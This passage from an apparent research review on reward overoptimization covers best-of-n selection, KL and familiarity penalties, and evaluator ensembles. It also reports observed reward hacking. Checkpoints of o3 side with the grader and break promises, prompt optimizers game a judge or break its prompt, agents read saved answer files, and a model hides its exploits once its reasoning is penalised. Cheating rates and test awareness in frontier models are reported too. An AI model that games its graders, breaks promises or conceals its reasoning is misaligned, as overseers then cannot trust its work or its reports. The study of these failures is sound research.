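| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
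| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The penalty prevented harm from the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two best. Replacing the weakest reward model with the strongest helped far more than adding the penalty. The table reports the penalty at its best setting for each case but best-of-n at only one very large n, which favours the penalty. Sriraman and Block observe that in these experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly either beat the chi-squared method or matched it with fewer samples.

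### Soft best-of-n

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study a simpler compromise. Soft best-of-n draws N samples and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). A small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives an unselected answer. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\ln\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

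The right-hand side never exceeds 1/β, so with β = 0.5 the divergence stays below 2 nats for any number of samples. Ordinary best-of-n passes 2 nats at n = 20.

Aminian and colleagues tested this by having a 1-billion-parameter model answer prompts from a safety dataset, with up to 256 samples per prompt. They used a language-model judge's harmlessness scores as the true scores. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. But the plotted scores ranged only from about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 for a strong reward model. Here too, softening made the weak evaluator less harmful but not very useful.

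### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Limits on distance restrain all unlikely answers, including those the evaluator judges correctly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the chi-squared method too conservative for this reason. Their method lowers an answer's score only if the answer looks unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the policy's ordinary answers, then subtract the network's prediction error from each answer's score. The error is large for answers unlike those the network trained on.

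They tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor only on grade-school maths (GSM8K). The table gives accuracy in percent at the best number of samples and at 512, the most they tried.

| Basis of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
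| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Combining the two reduced the decline in all three cases, though only slightly on MATH-500. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked even better. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Much of the improvement may therefore come from choosing typical, correctly formatted answers rather than from identifying the evaluator's errors.

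The method cannot help with errors that look ordinary, such as the student-like mistakes that Wang's judges accepted. A network that flags strange answers would probably miss these, and it would also lower the score of a correct answer that used an unusual method.

### Ensembles of evaluators

If evaluators make different errors, using several of them should expose overrated answers. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining reward models. Suppose one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points and the other four score it correctly. Averaging the scores leaves the answer rated 2 points too high. Taking the lowest score removes the error, and prevents overrating whenever at least one model does not overrate the answer. The third method subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. The variance here is 16, so a multiplier of 0.1 reduces the error to 0.4 points.

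All three fail when every model makes the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that such an error can't be detected from scores alone. If five judges all give a flattering reply a 9, it may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 6 and all five overrated it by 3. The scores and the disagreement among the judges are the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much an ensemble helps when errors are partly shared. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

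$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

fully independent judges. They found that four real judges were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and any noise in those scores looks like an error that all the judges share.

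An ensemble with an effective size of 1.5 judges (J_eff = 1.5) still allows more search than a single judge. The bound on how much best-of-n overestimates the sample it selects is proportional to √(ln n / J_eff), so the bound is the same for this ensemble at n = 1,000 as for a single judge at n = 100.

In one experiment, a very weak policy answered grade-school maths problems 32 times each. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges, instead of one judge's score, raised the share of problems with a correct selected answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overestimation more clearly. The five-judge average selected a correct answer on 10% of problems, while a perfect selector would have reached about 37%. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement or weighting the judges was not detectably better than the plain average.

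More varied evaluators share fewer errors. According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before they are trained to score answers than when they differ only because of that training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes these members as models pretrained separately from different random starting points. The members still shared some errors.

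Such variety requires extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this as a drawback of ensembles and aims to estimate a single reward model's uncertainty instead. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces the extra memory and computation by giving one shared network several separate scoring layers, but these layers probably share more errors than separate models would.

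Selection can also find the errors that remain, as it did when Zhou trained a policy on the unanimous verdict of three judges.

### Limits over repeated rounds

Limiting selection in each round does not limit the total over many rounds. Suppose a developer runs best-of-16, trains the policy to imitate the winners, and repeats the process with the new policy and the same evaluator. A share u of the original policy's answers scores below quantile u. If imitation is perfect, that share falls to u^16 among the first round's winners and u^256 among the second's. Five rounds are then exactly equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, although no round draws more than 16 samples per prompt. The KL divergence from the original policy is 12.9 nats after five rounds, compared with 1.84 after one.

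Selection under a KL penalty also accumulates over rounds if each round measures distance from the latest policy. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor of exp(score/β), so ten rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. The answer that needed a lead of 14β to rise from one in a million to about one half needs a lead of only 1.4β over ten rounds. Likewise, five rounds of training a model to imitate its own 10% quantilizer would select from the top 1 in 100,000 of the original model's answers.

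Measuring every round's distance from the first policy prevents this. The optimum then stays the same no matter how many times the developer repeats the training. But the policy has to stay near that starting point, which limits how much it can improve. A developer who wants a much more capable model will eventually have to move the starting point.

Real training is also less predictable than these calculations suggest. Afrin and Shihab's search guarantees can cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the evaluator's errors remain as small and well-behaved on new answers as on old ones. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when the policy changes during training. New training data can restore the condition only if the people or models that supply the data recognize the evaluator's errors on the selected answers.

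## What has been observed in large training runs and working systems

The experiments so far mostly used small models and short training runs. Commercial developers train much larger models for much longer, and some businesses let one language model revise a working system to raise the scores it gets from another model. Evidence from these settings better reflects practice but is harder to interpret, because developers change many things at once.

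### A model that follows its grader

Gao and colleagues thought more capable systems might deliberately exploit their evaluators. A policy could do this only if it based its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for this tendency in a large training run.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from the reinforcement learning that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. A model that seeks the grader's approval acts just like one that serves its users as long as the grader rewards good service. To tell the two apart, the researchers made the model believe that pleasing the grader conflicted with serving users.

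In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of a checkpoint on about 9,000 invented articles, memos and manuals in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy favoured the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the grader had more influence than users did. The documents never showed a model obeying either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test.

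Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over training when the documents put two of those other parties in conflict.

A further experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

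| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

The model also wrote more about graders as this training went on. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about rewards and oversight also increased in both alignment and capability tests. In at least one test, it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase there.

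Turner argued that a model trained on a grader's scores need not end up pursuing high scores. These results suggest that it can move toward pursuing them. They do not show that more training led the model to exploit more errors, since OpenAI observed very little successful exploitation of graders during this stage. The evidence also comes from a single training run, and the increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the other two.

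A model also becomes more capable during training, so comparing early and late checkpoints cannot separate the effect of selection pressure from that of capability. Højmark and colleagues did examine whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the change.

They also tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests used to grade them. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

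### Prompt revision without training

Selection can also act on the wording of a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in commercial use that review contracts and code. In the contract systems, one language model follows a prompt to review clauses, a second judges the reviews, and others diagnose the failures and rewrite the prompt. These systems keep a new prompt if the measured pass rate does not fall.

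In one case, the judge checked whether the reviewer's explanation of a faulty clause matched a human expert's, but gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer, the model that rewrites prompts, added an instruction for the reviewer to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer identified faulty clauses no more precisely than before.

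The test sets for this kind of work had fewer than 20 cases each, so 23.1% probably means 3 of 13. The 80.0% figure can't be a whole number of cases out of 13, so the two figures may cover different numbers of cases. Even so, the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is too large to be chance, since repeating an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case.

Wahi's runs applied little selection pressure by best-of-n measures, typically lasting about five rounds with only a few drafts in each. But the optimizer worked from a diagnosis of the cases the judge had failed, so it did not have to find the judge's weakness by blind sampling. An informed search can find an error in far fewer attempts than the rare-error arithmetic suggests, so a low limit on the number of candidates gives less protection against it.

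The judge was also roughly as capable as the optimizer, since all the models came from two capability tiers of a single family released in 2026. The case is therefore one of the few observations of a closely matched evaluator and optimizer at commercial scale, although it is only one incident and Wahi did not set it up as an experiment.

Developers often guard against overfitting by holding back some cases for testing, as Wahi did. On the largest test set, a round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases used for revision and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The similar gains are evidence that the system had not memorized cases. They are weaker evidence that its work improved, because the same judge scored both groups, and a stock passage that the judge scores highly would raise the pass rate on new cases too.

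Wahi's systems also exploited errors outside the judge. An early prototype revised a judge's prompt to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimizer replaced the entire list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding program silently filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the judge's own scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

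In another case, agents found saved files containing the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in a test set, compared with 68.1% without the files. A more capable judge would not have prevented either failure. Wahi addressed them by isolating the agents, checking new prompts with ordinary programs whose rejections the judge cannot override, and adding test cases that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating.

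The judge was harder to improve. Four rounds of changes to its criteria and instructions did not increase its exact agreement with reference ratings on 54 code directories, most of which a language model had rated. Requiring the judge to give reasons before a score raised the number of exact matches from 23 to 28, but the original prompt had produced 25.

### When the evaluator reads the policy's reasoning

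Turner's critics suggested that an evaluator could read the policy's reasoning and penalize any attempt to exploit the evaluator. A Google training run illustrates a risk of doing this during training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model wrote less about shortcuts but did not take fewer of them.

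Google's safety report describes this as a small run that did not contribute to any production model. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of exploits stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Selection had favoured reasoning that looked clean, which the model could produce while still using exploits.

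This possibility makes improvements after safety training harder to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether o3 would falsify records, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model. The share of samples with reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing about it.

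### Low cheating rates in some capable models

If stronger training and greater capability always led to more exploitation, the newest models should cheat the most. Tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, do not fit that pattern. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are five of the 20 models it covers:

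| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The model with the lowest cheating rate is among the most capable available, and the rates of two models from the same developer differ almost eightfold. Highly capable models therefore don't necessarily cheat more, at least in tests like these.

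*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests, although every model tried to cheat some of the time. AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them, including training meant to align them with people's intentions. Its figures are lower bounds because the language model used to detect cheating may have missed some. If more capable models hide their cheating better, their figures would be the most understated.

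Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. A prompt that listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more when told not to.

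A low rate of misbehavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

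In the o3 experiment, the late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only those results would have thought it more honest than the early checkpoint.

### Why these observations do not isolate selection pressure

A direct test of the rare-error argument would hold the policy and evaluator fixed and vary the amount of optimization, as Gao and colleagues did. Developers rarely publish the number of training steps, the number of scored answers or the KL divergence for commercial models. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash because it was under less selection pressure, or even though it was under more. The models may also differ in size, training tasks, evaluators and safety training.

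Developers also repair their graders and training tasks as they discover exploits. A low cheating rate in a finished model may therefore mean that people removed the evaluator's errors in time, as Byrnes argued they could. The low rates would be stronger evidence for this if developers reported which exploits appeared in training and what they did about each one.

Many of the graders in these reports are also software tests or rules about permitted actions, not judgments of value. When a model edits the tests that grade it, a developer can recognize the exploit and block access to the files. Gray Swan's scenarios likewise involve conduct that others can identify as wrong. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. There is no such obvious sign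 when an answer wrongly persuades an evaluator that people would approve of it on reflection. Wahi's contract explanations are closer to this case, but human decisions about each clause exposed the judge's error.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 217 of which a language model labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the incidents, and calculating a rate of reward hacking would require knowing how many tasks the agents completed. People also report only the failures they notice, so the collection will miss wrong answers that convinced the user.
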